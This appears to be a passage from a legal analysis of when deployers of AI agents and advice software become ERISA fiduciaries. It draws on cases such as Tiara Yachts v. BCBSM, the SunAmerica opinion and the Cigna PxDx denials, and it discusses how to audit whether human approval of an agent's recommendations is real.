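Jonker's other main reason was that flip logic affected many customers. He relied on *DeLuca v. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan* (2010), in which the Sixth Circuit held that BCBSM was not acting as a fiduciary when it negotiated prices with hospitals. The plaintiff in *DeLuca* said that BCBSM had accepted higher prices for two groups of plans, including his employer's, in return for lower prices for a third.

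Bloomekatz distinguished the cases by BCBSM's role in each. In *DeLuca* it was acting as a distributor of health care, setting prices for a broad range of customers, and nobody alleged that it had wasted plan money under its control. The parties in *DeLuca* agreed that BCBSM was a fiduciary when it processed claims, which was the work Tiara Yachts was complaining about. Jonker's approach would also have had an absurd result, because an administrator that wasted the money of every plan it ran would escape liability, while one that wasted a single plan's money would not.

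This is probably the most important part of the opinion for companies that deploy agents, since they often give all their customers the same model and instructions. A deployer could not avoid fiduciary status by showing that its agent overpays everyone's claims in the same way. *DeLuca* would still help a deployer with decisions about its own business, such as raising its subscription price or negotiating a bulk discount on computing power, which may change what every plan pays without giving the deployer control of any plan's money.

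### A fixed percentage of a changeable amount

The court analyzed the 30% fee under the part of the definition that does require discretion. An administrator does not become a fiduciary by collecting a specific amount of pay set by its contract. BCBSM argued that 30% was fixed, but Bloomekatz asked, "percentage of what?" BCBSM's handling of claims affected the number and size of overpayments, so if the complaint is right, BCBSM had discretion over what it earned.

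BCBSM also argued that too many steps separated the payment from the fee, since outside firms found the errors and providers had to be willing to return the money. The court replied that earlier cases had not depended on the number of steps. In *Central Valley Ag Cooperative v. Leonard* (2021), the Eighth Circuit had held that a bill reviewer that was paid 30% of savings was not a fiduciary, because the plan could freely reject its recommendations. Tiara Yachts had no similar control over BCBSM's payments.

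Suppose a deployer sells a claims agent and also charges a share of the money saved when a second agent corrects the first one's errors. Even if the contract stated both prices, the deployer could still be in BCBSM's position, because it would earn more from the second agent when the first made more mistakes. The Sixth Circuit left open whether a company that pays itself directly out of plan assets also becomes a fiduciary by controlling those assets.

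### Back in the trial court

Jonker denied a second motion to dismiss that August in a one-page *Order* (2025). BCBSM then filed an answer denying wrongdoing. It says the contract specifically allowed it to pay out-of-network providers their full charges so that they would not bill patients for the difference. This could be a good defence on the merits. Patients who avoid a surprise bill have gained something from flip logic, and if the contract permitted the payments, BCBSM may not have wasted the money. But the defence concerns whether BCBSM misused its control, not whether it had any.

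Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan (BCBSM) also argues that Tiara Yachts agreed to the 30% fee in writing and gave up its claims when it accepted a final settlement of $52,950. BCBSM has countersued, saying that Tiara Yachts was also a fiduciary and should share any liability because it failed to monitor BCBSM. The counterclaims state that the contract gave BCBSM authority to "make final benefit determinations". That statement is awkward for BCBSM because its final authority over claims is what made it look like a fiduciary on appeal.

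The parties have since fought over records. In its *Plaintiff/Counter-Defendant's Renewed Motion to Compel Production of Interrogatory Responses and Documents* (2026), Tiara Yachts alleges that BCBSM handed over claims data with the pricing-method column blank, although BCBSM had confirmed that this was one of five fields needed to identify flip-logic claims. On August 17, Magistrate Judge Ray Kent's *Order* (2026) postponed the hearing to September 17 so that the parties could consider settling the claims about flip logic and the fee. Jonker's *Second Order Amending Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the parties until December 29, 2026 to gather evidence and until January 28, 2027 to ask him to decide the case without a trial. As of the August hearing, no court had found that BCBSM overpaid a claim or breached a duty.

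Other employers have sued over the same fee. Becker's Payer Issues' *BCBS Michigan to face proposed class action over shared savings fees* reports that Wesco, a chain of gas station convenience stores, wants to represent every self-funded plan and employer that paid the fee, possibly thousands of plans. Wesco argues that it can sue on behalf of all of them because the fee program was uniform. Jonker, who had once treated BCBSM's uniform claims processing as a reason to dismiss Tiara Yachts' suit, refused to dismiss Wesco's case too, in a July *Order* (2026).

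### Who has the last word

BCBSM's best precedent was *Massachusetts Laborers' Health & Welfare Fund v. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts*, which the First Circuit decided in 2023. The plan in that case also accused its administrator of paying providers more than the negotiated prices, and the administrator won. As Bloomekatz describes the arrangement, the administrator calculated the price of each claim under the contract. The plan then checked whether the patient was eligible, decided the claim and gave final approval before the administrator wrote the check. The First Circuit considered writing the check mechanical and held that the administrator lacked "meaningful control" over the payments.

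The cases are consistent if control means the power to determine what happens to the money. Any control is then enough, but writing a check is not by itself control. In Massachusetts the plan kept that power, because no payment went out until the plan had approved it. According to Tiara Yachts, BCBSM's software applied BCBSM's own rule and BCBSM paid without the plan's prior approval. On this reading, control requires the final say over whether, when, to whom or how much the plan pays, but not a choice among permitted outcomes.

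The Sixth Circuit calls this "practical control", a phrase it borrowed from *IT Corporation*. In *Briscoe v. Fine* (2006), the court held that an administrator was a fiduciary for plan money that it could distribute both during its contract and after the contract ended. The U.S. Department of Labor reads *Briscoe* to mean that a company has control if it has the power to write checks on plan funds and uses that power. In *Guyan*, the administrator similarly controlled where the plans' money was deposited and how and when it was paid out.

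### Payment credentials

A payment credential is a password, key or token that lets software instruct a bank to move money. None of these cases involved an AI agent, but they suggest how much control different permissions would give its deployer:

| What the agent may do | Who has the last word on a payment? | Does the deployer control plan assets? |
|---|---|---|
| Look at balances and past payments | Someone else | No |
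| Prepare a payment for a plan official to approve | The official, if the review is real | Probably not, as in *Massachusetts Laborers* |
| Send a particular payment that the plan has already approved | The plan | Probably not |
| Apply the employer's fixed rule and send the money | Nobody at the plan, once the rule is in place | Probably, but this is unsettled |
| Decide the amount or the payee and send the money | The deployer | Yes, as in *Tiara Yachts* |
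| Choose where the money waits or when it goes out | The deployer | Probably, as in *Guyan* |

The hardest case is an agent that applies the employer's own fixed rule. Suppose the employer wrote the 14-day limit into its plan, and an administrator's agent checks each bill against the limit and pays at once. The administrator could compare itself to the bookkeeping service in *IT Corporation*, which pays a hospital only when a fiduciary tells it to. It would also have a better argument than BCBSM, which allegedly wrote its own rule and had authority to grant or deny claims. Bloomekatz relied on that authority when she distinguished the Massachusetts case.

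But the bookkeeper has an instruction for that particular check, while the employer in this example has approved only a rule and learns about each payment after the money has gone. If the agent pays the wrong hospital, nobody at the plan could have stopped it. In the Sixth Circuit, the administrator would probably be a fiduciary for the payments because it had the power to write checks and used it. The outcome is less certain in the First Circuit, where a court might treat the rule as the plan's final approval.

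Even so, the administrator would be a fiduciary only for what it controlled. It would have to take care to send the right amount to the right hospital, but it would not have to defend the employer's 14-day limit.

Some common safeguards would make less difference than a deployer might expect. A cap of $5,000 per payment limits how much an agent can lose, but the agent still decides every payment below the cap. A list of approved hospitals limits who can receive money, but the agent may still decide how much they get. An approval step could make a difference if the approver actually decides whether to make each payment.

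An unused credential should not be enough to make an agent a fiduciary, since unused power over plan assets does not count, but leaving the credential active is still risky. The administrator in *Briscoe* could still distribute the plan's money after its contract ended, so a deployer should cancel its agent's access the day a customer leaves.

### Does the test catch too much?

Many companies handle a plan's money without any role in running the plan. A bank holds the account, and a payment processor, which carries out transfers for others, sends $4,000 to the hospital. Read literally, "any authority or control" might cover both.

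Courts have partly dealt with this. In its brief, the Department of Labor acknowledges that custody alone is not control, citing the Sixth Circuit's *McLemore v. Regions Bank* (2012). A processor that only follows the administrator's instructions has more than custody, since it also moves the money. But the administrator decides where the money goes, so the processor is in much the same position as the check-writer in Massachusetts.

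The case is harder if the processor has its own fraud-detection agent. Suppose the agent freezes the $4,000 for three days because the hospital has changed its bank details. The processor has now affected when the plan pays, and the Sixth Circuit in *Guyan* counted control over timing. Saying that the agent screens every customer's transfers in the same way would be a weak defence, because *Tiara Yachts* rejected a very similar one. The processor could compare its fraud checks to the price negotiations in *DeLuca*, which were part of BCBSM's own business, but nobody in *DeLuca* claimed that BCBSM had wasted plan money under its control.

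A better test is who makes the final decision about the payment. If the agent holds the payment until the administrator confirms it, the administrator still decides what happens to the money. If the agent can permanently cancel the payment or send the money to a different account, the processor looks much more like a fiduciary for that act.

A broad definition can be harmful even though it applies one act at a time. If every bank and processor had a fiduciary's liability, some would refuse to work for benefit plans and others would charge more, and the plans would probably bear the cost.

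## When software gives investment advice

A company whose program recommends investments can be a fiduciary under the second route in ERISA's definition if it receives "a fee or other compensation, direct or indirect", for the advice. This is true even if the program controls no money and workers can ignore its recommendations. US law has dealt with software more directly for investment advice than elsewhere in ERISA, because financial firms wanted to sell computer-generated advice to workers with 401(k) accounts two decades before ChatGPT appeared. A 401(k) is a retirement account that a worker holds through an employer and usually invests by choosing from a menu of funds.

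### The five-part test

The statute does not define investment advice, but a 1975 regulation does, and the Department of Labor's *Retirement Security Rule* (2026) reprints it. Lawyers divide the regulation into five parts, and an adviser must meet all of them:

1. The adviser gives an opinion on the value of securities or other property, or recommends investing in, buying or selling them.
2. The adviser does this on a regular basis.
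3. The adviser does it under a mutual agreement, arrangement or understanding with the plan or one of its fiduciaries.
4. Both sides understand that the advice will be a primary basis for investment decisions.
5. Both sides understand that the advice will be individualized to the plan's particular needs.

Recommendations are fairly easy to recognize. A program makes one when it tells a worker to move half her savings into a bond fund, but not when it only explains how bond funds work. A consultant who gives a single opinion, however important, does not meet the regular-basis requirement. The mutual understanding can be unwritten, so a court can infer it from how the parties behaved, but an investor who privately relies on a newspaper column has no such understanding with the columnist. The advice need only be *a* primary basis for decisions, so two advisers to the same investor can both qualify.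 Individualized advice has to respond to the investor's own circumstances, which excludes a newsletter that recommends the same ten stocks to every subscriber, even if they all buy them.

The regulation also treats someone as giving investment advice if they make recommendations and have discretion to buy or sell for the plan, even if they don't meet the other four parts of the test.

### The 2024 rule

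The requirement that advice be given on a regular basis has caused years of litigation. A worker who leaves a job may ask an insurance agent whether to move her 401(k) savings into an individual retirement account, a transfer called a rollover. It may be the largest financial decision of her life, but she needs advice on it only once, so the agent can say he does not advise her regularly.

The Department of Labor has tried three times to extend fiduciary duties to rollover advice. Mercer's *Court overturns DOL guidance on rollover advice* recounts the first two. A 2016 regulation broadened the definition of advice, and the Fifth Circuit vacated it in 2018. In 2020 the Department kept the five-part test from 1975 but explained, in the preamble to a new exemption, that some rollover recommendations would count as advice given on a regular basis. Federal courts in Florida and Texas rejected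 parts of that reading in 2023 and 2025. In April 2024 the Department issued a rule replacing the test. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed* (2026), that rule would have applied the highest legal standard of care to one-time rollovers.

The Department of Labor's 2024 rule never took effect. Two federal courts in Texas suspended it in July 2024, and the Fifth Circuit dismissed the government's appeal in November 2025 at the government's request. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Order and Final Judgment* (2026) vacated the rule on March 12, and the Northern District did the same five days later. The Department put the 1975 wording back into the Code of Federal Regulations and now treats the whole 2020 preamble as vacated too. The Department of Labor (2026) announced in a news release that it had no current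 plans for another rule. It objected that the 2024 rule had covered brokers and insurance agents who had no "relationship of trust and confidence" with their clients. The 1975 test therefore governs advice from software as well as from people.

### SunAmerica's outside expert

In 2001 SunAmerica, a financial firm, wanted to offer a program to tell workers how to divide their retirement savings among the funds in their employers' plans. Some of those funds would be SunAmerica's own, which created a conflict of interest. For example, if the program moved $50,000 from an outside fund into a SunAmerica fund with a 0.8% annual advisory fee, SunAmerica's group would earn an extra $400 a year. Section 406(b) forbids a fiduciary to use its authority to increase its own pay, so SunAmerica asked for an exemption.

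The Department of Labor replied in *Advisory Opinion 2001-09A* (2001) that SunAmerica did not need an exemption. An independent financial expert, which PLANSPONSOR identifies as Ibbotson, would design the portfolios and control the program that matched each worker to one. In one version of the service, workers could accept or ignore the recommendation, and in the other the program applied it automatically. SunAmerica could give the expert research and even algorithms, but it could not change the program's output. Its payments to the expert could not exceed 5% of the expert's annual gross income or depend on how much SunAmerica's funds earned from the recommendations.

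The Department concluded that SunAmerica would be a fiduciary for both versions and would have to choose and monitor its advisory service prudently. It could not consider its own fees when choosing the expert. But the individual recommendations would not result from SunAmerica's exercise of authority for purposes of section 406(b), so the extra fees would not in themselves violate that section. PLANSPONSOR's *IMHO* says that within months nearly every large provider seemed to have set up a similar program.

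The opinion limited SunAmerica's role because an independent expert was in charge of the method, and it still held SunAmerica responsible for choosing that expert. It does not establish a general rule that firms, including AI companies, are not responsible for recommendations their software makes.

A company would also find it hard to give up control of a language model's output as SunAmerica did. A deployer normally writes instructions that apply to every conversation, and a sentence such as "mention our own funds first" could change the recommendations. Any background material the deployer includes may also shift the model's answer, whereas SunAmerica's expert could read the firm's research and disregard it. A deployer could probably rely on the SunAmerica opinion only if an independent expert controlled the instructions, the documents and the choice of model.

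### Congress's rules for computer models

In 2006 Congress added another way to handle the same conflict. Section 408(g) of ERISA lets an adviser receive fees that the self-dealing rules would otherwise forbid, provided it gives the advice under an "eligible investment advice arrangement". The Department of Labor explained in its 2011 rule that there are two kinds of arrangement. One limits the adviser's pay so that it does not vary with the investments the worker chooses. The other requires a certified computer model, which must:

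- apply generally accepted investment theories that take account of the past returns of different kinds of assets;
- use relevant information about the worker, which may include age, risk tolerance and other sources of income;
- use objective criteria to build portfolios from the plan's investment options;
- avoid bias toward investments offered by the adviser or its business partners;
- consider all the plan's options and give none of them inappropriate weight.

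An "eligible investment expert" has to certify that the model meets these requirements before the adviser uses it. The adviser needs another certification after any material modification, according to J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher. That could be a burden for a company that updates its language model every few months.

Section 408(g) also treats anyone who develops or markets the model as a fiduciary. This goes well beyond the five-part test, which could easily miss a developer that has never dealt with the plan. Congress probably did this because it was letting advisers profit from their own recommendations, and whoever builds a model largely determines what it will recommend. Without this provision, a worker who received biased advice might find the seller blaming a developer that owed her no duty.

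Several firms could then be fiduciaries for the same model, so Congress allowed the Department of Labor to let one of them take on that status alone, which the Department did in a rule at 29 CFR 2550.408g-2. The firm must develop or market the model, belong to one of the listed categories of financial firm, and sign a document acknowledging that it elects to be the only fiduciary on that ground. Whoever authorized the arrangement for the plan must receive the document. The election relieves the other firms only of the status that comes from developing or marketing the model, so a firm that also controlled the plan's money would still be a fiduciary.

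These provisions apply only to firms that use the exemption. A developer does not become a fiduciary under section 408(g) just because somebody asks its chatbot about a pension. An adviser needs an exemption only if it has a conflict, and even then it can choose other routes. One is to rely on the SunAmerica opinion. The Department of Labor noted in 2009 that Senator Mike Enzi, who chaired the conference committee, had described keeping that opinion intact as one of its goals. Groom Law Group (2022) describes another route, in which the adviser levels its fees or offsets them against what the funds pay it.

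The Department's 2020 exemption is less useful for software. It excludes "robo-advice", which it defines as advice generated solely by an interactive website from the investor's personal information, without any personal interaction with an investment professional. The exemption defines an investment professional as an individual, so chatting with an AI agent would not count as such interaction.

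### Robo-advisers and language models

A robo-adviser is an online service that chooses and manages a customer's investments automatically. *Agentic AI* (2026) dates the first commercial ones in the US, such as Betterment and Wealthfront, to about 2008–2012. The customer fills in a questionnaire, and the software assigns a risk category that determines the portfolio.

These services operate under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which makes investment advisers fiduciaries for their clients. According to the Cato Institute's *AI Will Revolutionise Financial Advice*, guidance issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2017 applied those duties to automated services too. The SEC proposed rules on advisers' use of predictive technology in 2023 but has since withdrawn them, according to ImpactAlpha's *Fiduciary duty in the age of AI*. So the duties still fall on the registered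 firm, whether or not its program exercised discretion. Registration did not guarantee good advice. *Agentic AI* cites research that found that the steps from questionnaire to portfolio were opaque, and that portfolios varied between providers more than differences in investment theory could explain.

Language models raise further problems. Lo and Ross (2024), in *Generative AI from Theory to Practice*, described the robo-advisers of the time as relatively simple forms of automated portfolio management, but found language models opaque and unpredictable. They warned that a model could give good and bad advice in the same convincing tone, and thought the models lacked the sense of responsibility that the law requires of a human adviser. But robo-adviser software has no sense of responsibility either, and the registered firm bears the responsibility. Lo told MIT Sloan that a chatbot that gives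 bad advice will not go to prison. A company can still be liable for what its chatbot recommends, but only if some law gives the company a duty.

Lo and Ross's newer article, *My Co-Pilot, My Friend*, compares how robo-advisers and language models meet duties of care and loyalty. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Lo & Ross on Large Language Models and Fiduciary Duty* (2026), they propose research on compliance modules for AI systems and on standards that regulators would help design.

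In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) also tested whether language models tailor their advice to the client. They invented 1,000 clients who varied in age, income, savings, debt and other respects, and had four OpenAI models divide each client's money among 20 investment products. They fitted simpler statistical models to predict the answers, and measured how much each fact about the client contributed to the predictions. The client's stated tolerance for risk contributed most, and for investments in stocks it accounted for 88% of the predictive weight with GPT-4o and 55% with GPT-5.4. Requiring the models to search the web first made the portfolios more diversified, but with three of the four models it also made different clients' portfolios more alike.

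Ross and Lo argue that a client's portfolio should not depend almost entirely on one answer, because she may be willing to take a risk that she cannot afford. A 63-year-old with $40,000 in savings might call herself an aggressive investor and still be unable to recover from a crash. They do not claim to know the right portfolio for each client.

Risk tolerance arguably ought to matter most, and Ross and Lo cite other researchers who consider the pattern broadly appropriate. GPT-5.4 also relied on it less than GPT-4o did, so later models may improve further. A traditional robo-adviser that sorts customers into a few risk categories might not do well on this test either. But the firm behind it can read and change the sorting rule, while a firm that uses a language model has to discover the pattern by experiment. An expert who had to certify a language model under section 408(g) could run much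 the same experiment.

### Asking a chatbot about a 401(k)

Suppose a 52-year-old worker gives a general chatbot her age, salary, savings and the list of funds in her 401(k) plan. It tells her to put 60% in a stock index fund and 40% in a bond fund. A man at another company has an advice agent through his employer's plan. The plan pays a financial firm to run the agent, which reviews his account every quarter.

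| Requirement | General chatbot, one conversation | Agent provided by the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Yes | Yes |
| Regular basis | No | Yes |
| Mutual understanding with the plan or its fiduciary | Doubtful | Yes |
| Understanding that the advice will be a primary basis for decisions | Doubtful, even if she follows it exactly | Probably |
| Understanding that the advice will be individualized | Doubtful, even though it used her details | Yes, if the firm offers tailored advice |
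| Fee or other compensation | Doubtful | Yes |

The firm behind the colleague's agent is very probably a fiduciary, while the company behind the general chatbot probably is not, even though the two workers may rely equally on the advice they receive.

The regulation requires regular advice "pursuant to a mutual agreement". If the first worker asks the chatbot the same question every month, she gets advice regularly, but her habit isn't an agreement. The company would have a weaker case against fiduciary status if it sold an agent that accepts standing tasks and she told it to check her account every month and recommend changes.

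The worker also can't create a mutual understanding by herself. Ross and Lo began their prompts by telling each model that it was "an experienced financial advisor". She could type the same words and the chatbot would probably respond as an advisor, but the company would not have agreed to anything. Terms of service that disclaim financial advice would also help the company, though less if it advertised the chatbot as a retirement planner.

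Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that fiduciary duties for AI should depend on how a company markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself, and how users rely on it. On this view, a chatbot's own speech can create the duty. ERISA's test is narrower because it requires a mutual understanding, which one person's reliance does not establish. Still, if a chatbot regularly promised users that it would look after their retirement savings, and the company knew about the promises but kept the chatbot running, a court might find that the company had accepted the arrangement.

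The company could also argue from the regulation's wording, which requires the understanding to be with "the plan or a fiduciary with respect to the plan". A worker does not become a fiduciary by directing her own account. The Department of Labor treated SunAmerica as a fiduciary for advice to individual workers, but a plan fiduciary had to approve SunAmerica's program first, and nobody at the worker's plan has approved her chatbot. A court might reject this argument because it would leave many workers without protection, but it is a reasonable reading of the text.

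Whether the company is paid for the advice is also uncertain. If the chatbot is free and carries no advertising, the company may earn nothing from her question. A subscriber pays the same each month whether she asks about index funds or recipes, so the company could say that she is paying for software. She could reply that advice is part of what she buys and that the statute covers indirect compensation. The company's argument would be much weaker if a fund manager paid it a commission each time a worker bought the recommended fund. Section 406(b) also prohibits fiduciaries from receiving that kind of payment.

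One part of the regulation's test is whether the parties understood that the adviser "will render individualized investment advice". A company that promised tailored advice and gave everyone nearly the same portfolio would seem to meet that part, even if it cited Ross and Lo's results to argue that its chatbot's advice was too generic to count as individualized. It would then have to explain why it hadn't tailored the advice as promised.

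The analysis changes if the worker lets an agent place trades in her account. If the agent recommends investments and has discretion to buy and sell them, its deployer falls within the regulation's shorter path, which does not require a regular basis or a mutual understanding. Placing the trades may also amount to control of plan assets, which would be enough by itself to make the deployer a fiduciary.

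The same regulation shows how detailed an instruction must be to leave no such discretion. A broker or bank does not become a fiduciary merely by carrying out a trade for a plan if an unaffiliated plan fiduciary's instructions specify the security, the quantity, a price range and a trading period of no more than five business days. This protection covers registered brokers, certain dealers and supervised banks, so a software company could not claim it directly, but it is a useful standard for agents. An agent told to sell 200 shares for $40 to $42 each by Friday has almost nothing left to decide, whereas one told to rebalance the account whenever it makes sense has to choose what to trade, how much and when.

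## Judging whether human approval keeps the decision with a person

Companies that deploy AI agents often say that the agent only recommends and a person decides. If that is true, the company may escape fiduciary status for the decision. The benefits manager in *Tocker* was not a fiduciary for the arrangement he devised, because his superiors adopted it. Similarly, the administrator in *Massachusetts Laborers* did not control payments that the plan had approved. But it is much less clear who decided when a person approves a proposal without reading it.

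### 300,000 denials in about 100 hours

In the fall of 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A medical director, one of the doctors Cigna employs to review claims, had signed the denial letter. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading* that the same director denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month.

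Cigna's internal documents showed that its doctors could use a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to reject a claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told Rucker and colleagues.

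At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. One doctor working full time could have finished them in two and a half weeks. If Cigna's doctors had spent five minutes on each request, they would have needed 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. At the average speed, the director who signed van Terheyden's letter would have needed only 20 hours for a month's 60,000 denials.

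Six patients sued Cigna in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*), alleging that PxDx flags treatments that do not match preset criteria and that Cigna's doctors then deny the claims for them in batches of hundreds or thousands.

Cigna gives a different account in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed. Cigna says it designed PxDx to speed up the approval of necessary care. According to Cigna, PxDx also identified claims that lacked a diagnosis code or other criterion in its coverage policies, and these went to medical directors. A director could approve the denial after looking at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate.

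In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using a "claim review process" to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. A functional test depends less on the name than on whether anyone exercised judgment after the system flagged a mismatch.

Cigna has a reasonable argument about speed. Suppose a policy covers a vitamin D test only for certain diagnoses, and the bill lists none of them. A doctor might need only a moment to confirm that, and the patient's records might add nothing. But then the doctor would only be checking the bill against a list, and the people who wrote the policy would have made the medical judgment, much as United Behavioral Health did with its guidelines in *Wit*.

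### What the judge decided

Cigna asked the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California to dismiss the patients' suit. In March 2025, District Judge Dale Drozd took the patients' allegations as true and granted Cigna's request only in part (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*).

According to the complaint, Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity. Cigna replied that the patients had themselves alleged that doctors used the PxDx algorithm, so doctors were making the decisions. Judge Drozd assumed for the sake of argument that he should defer to Cigna's reading of the plans, but still rejected it. He held that Cigna's reading, which allowed an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", conflicted with the plans' plain language, and that the patients had adequately alleged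 a breach of fiduciary duty.

He raised the point again when discussing a California statute that lets only a licensed physician or other competent health professional deny care as medically unnecessary. He wrote that at 1.2 seconds per request, the doctors allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

Cigna was already the named claims administrator for these plans, and it did not dispute that it was acting as a fiduciary. So the case concerns whether a fiduciary breaches its duty by handing over to software a judgment that the plan assigned to a doctor. It does not decide whether an approval step can make a company a fiduciary or stop it from being one. The ruling also depends on what the plans promised. Patients whose plan said nothing about medical directors would have to argue instead that denying claims this way was careless or disloyal.

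Much of the suit failed.

| Claim | Who could continue | Who could not, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits owed under the plan | Nobody | All six, because they did not identify plan terms that covered their treatment. Randall Rentsch had also sued too late |
| Breach of fiduciary duty | Samantha Dababneh, Rentsch and Abdulhussein Abbas | Suzanne Kisting-Leung, Christina Thornhill and Amanda Bredlow, because the evidence showed that Cigna had not used PxDx on their claims |
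| Unfair competition under California law | Dababneh and Abbas | The same three women, for the same reason, and Rentsch, who had sued too late |

The three women lost because a Cigna medical officer, Julie Kessel, stated that Cigna sends a separate letter for every PxDx denial and had sent none for their claims. They believed that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence to rebut her statement. Workers who challenge an AI agent's decision will often face the same difficulty, since the deployer keeps the records of who or what decided.

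The plaintiffs chose not to amend their complaint. By August 2026, when the parties filed the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), only Dababneh and Rentsch remained as plaintiffs. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers were questioning its witnesses jointly for this case and a similar one in Connecticut, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*. The parties proposed October 29, 2026 as the deadline for asking Drozd to let the suit proceed on behalf of a class. He has set the trial for November 30, 2027, so the 1.2-second figure is still an allegation.

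### A real chance to refuse

Cigna's doctors worked for Cigna, but often a company proposes something that its customer must accept or refuse. Two appeals courts have considered when a customer's power to refuse keeps the company from being a fiduciary. Both cases concern interest rates on 401(k) savings, and neither involves AI.

In the Tenth Circuit's *Teets v. Great-West Life* (2019), the insurer Great-West offered a fund that guaranteed savers' principal and the interest they had earned. Great-West set the interest rate every quarter and kept the difference between that rate and what its own investments earned. Between 2008 and 2016 the rate fell from 3.55% to 1.10%, while Great-West's margin stayed at roughly two to three percentage points. John Teets sued on behalf of about 270,000 savers, alleging that Great-West had set the rate for its own benefit.

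The court drew a two-part test from earlier cases:

1. Did the provider merely follow a specific term that it and the plan had negotiated at arm's length? If so, it is not a fiduciary for that act.
2. If it acted on its own authority instead, could the plan, or perhaps its participants, freely reject the decision or leave? If so, it is still not a fiduciary. If they could not, it is one.

Great-West failed the first part because its contract let it choose a rate but did not specify one. It passed the second because savers could withdraw their money at any time without a fee, so, as Holland & Knight (2019) summarized the ruling, Great-West could not force its rate on anyone unwilling. Great-West had reserved the right to make a departing *plan* wait up to 12 months for its money, but there was no evidence that it had ever done so.

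A year later, the Eighth Circuit applied the same test to a very similar product and reached the opposite result. Judge Benton (2020) held in *Frederick Rozo v. Principal Life Insurance Co* that Principal was a fiduciary when it set its rate.

| | *Teets* | *Rozo* |
|---|---|---|
| How often the provider set a rate | Every quarter | Every six months |
| Did the contract specify the rate? | No | No |
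| Notice before the rate took effect | At least two business days | Typically a month |
| What it cost a plan to leave | A wait of up to 12 months, if Great-West insisted | A 5% charge or a 12-month wait |
| What it cost a saver to leave | No fee, but the plan could not offer comparable funds | No comparable investment for three months |
| Was the provider a fiduciary for the rate? | No | Yes |

Principal argued that its contract authorized it to set the rate. Benton replied that permission to choose a rate is not a specific term, because the employer has not agreed to any particular rate until Principal proposes one. Principal also pointed out that the employer had accepted the 5% charge when it signed the contract. Benton answered that the relevant choice was the one the employer had when it received the proposed rate. Individual savers could leave freely, but this did not help Principal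 because the employer could not.

The 5% charge could easily determine whether an employer accepts a rate cut. Suppose a plan has $10 million in the fund and Principal cuts the rate by a quarter of a percentage point. The cut would cost savers $25,000 a year, but leaving immediately would cost $500,000, as much as the cut would cost over 20 years. Most employers would accept the cut, but that wouldn't show that they approved of it.

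*Teets* is harder to accept. Great-West barred plans that offered its fund from also offering comparable low-risk funds, so a saver who disliked the new rate could move only to a different kind of investment. The Tenth Circuit held that Teets had not produced enough evidence that this restriction, or the possible 12-month wait, had prevented anyone from rejecting a rate. Under the court's approach, a power to refuse counts unless the plaintiff shows that something prevented people from using it.

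As a fiduciary, Principal had to defend its rate, and it did so successfully. After a trial, the district court found that Principal had set the rate in the savers' interests, since a guarantee that is too generous may not last, and that its charges were reasonable. The Eighth Circuit upheld that judgment in a second opinion, *Frederick Rozo v. Principal Life Insurance Co* (Judge Smith, 2022).

### Checking an approval step

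These cases suggest five things to check when a deployer says that a person makes the final decision: how long the person spends on each item, what information they see, how often they disagree, what consequences they face for refusing, and what happens if they do nothing. No court has adopted this list. For example, an agent that reads the file of the stroke patient who needs a third week of rehabilitation has a real choice to make.

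Time per item is the easiest to measure. A reviewer who receives 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. That might be enough to confirm that a bill lacks a code, but nobody could read a hospital file in that time and decide whether a patient can safely go home. The average can mislead, because a doctor might study ten claims carefully and approve the other 390 in one batch. An auditor should look at how the times are distributed, and separate the claims that require judgment from those that don't.

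The reviewer also needs enough information to reach a different conclusion. If the agent's summary says that the stroke patient can continue her therapy at home, but omits a note that she lives alone and cannot climb stairs, a conscientious doctor might approve the denial after ten minutes' thought. The doctor would have made a decision, but based on facts the agent had selected. At a minimum, the doctor should see the plan's wording and be able to open the patient's records, and the logs should show whether the doctor opened them. By Cigna's own account, its directors could approve a PxDx denial using codes, a policy and basic claim information.

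An override rate is the share of recommendations that the reviewer changes. A low rate could mean that the agent is very good or that nobody is checking. The deployer can find out which by having independent reviewers decide a sample of the same claims without seeing the agent's answers. Suppose the independent reviewers decided 120 of 1,000 claims differently from the agent, and the regular reviewers changed only 10. The regular reviewers then accepted at least 110 recommendations that the independent reviewers would have changed. Competent doctors may disagree about some of those claims, but a reviewer who almost never disagrees with the agent where others often do is probably not exercising much judgment of her own.

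Another method is to plant errors. The deployer could mix in 50 files with clearly wrong recommendations, such as a denial that cites another patient's scan, and count how many the reviewers catch. A low override rate is reassuring if they catch 47, but not if they catch five. The deployer would have to withdraw the planted recommendations before they affected anyone.

*Rozo* shows why it matters how difficult it is to refuse. An employee who reviews claims faces no surrender charge, but her employer can discourage her from refusing in other ways. If she can approve a denial with one click but has to write a 15-minute explanation to reverse it, 12 reversals take three hours of her day. A quota of 400 claims would make that impossible, even though her screen has a button for refusing.

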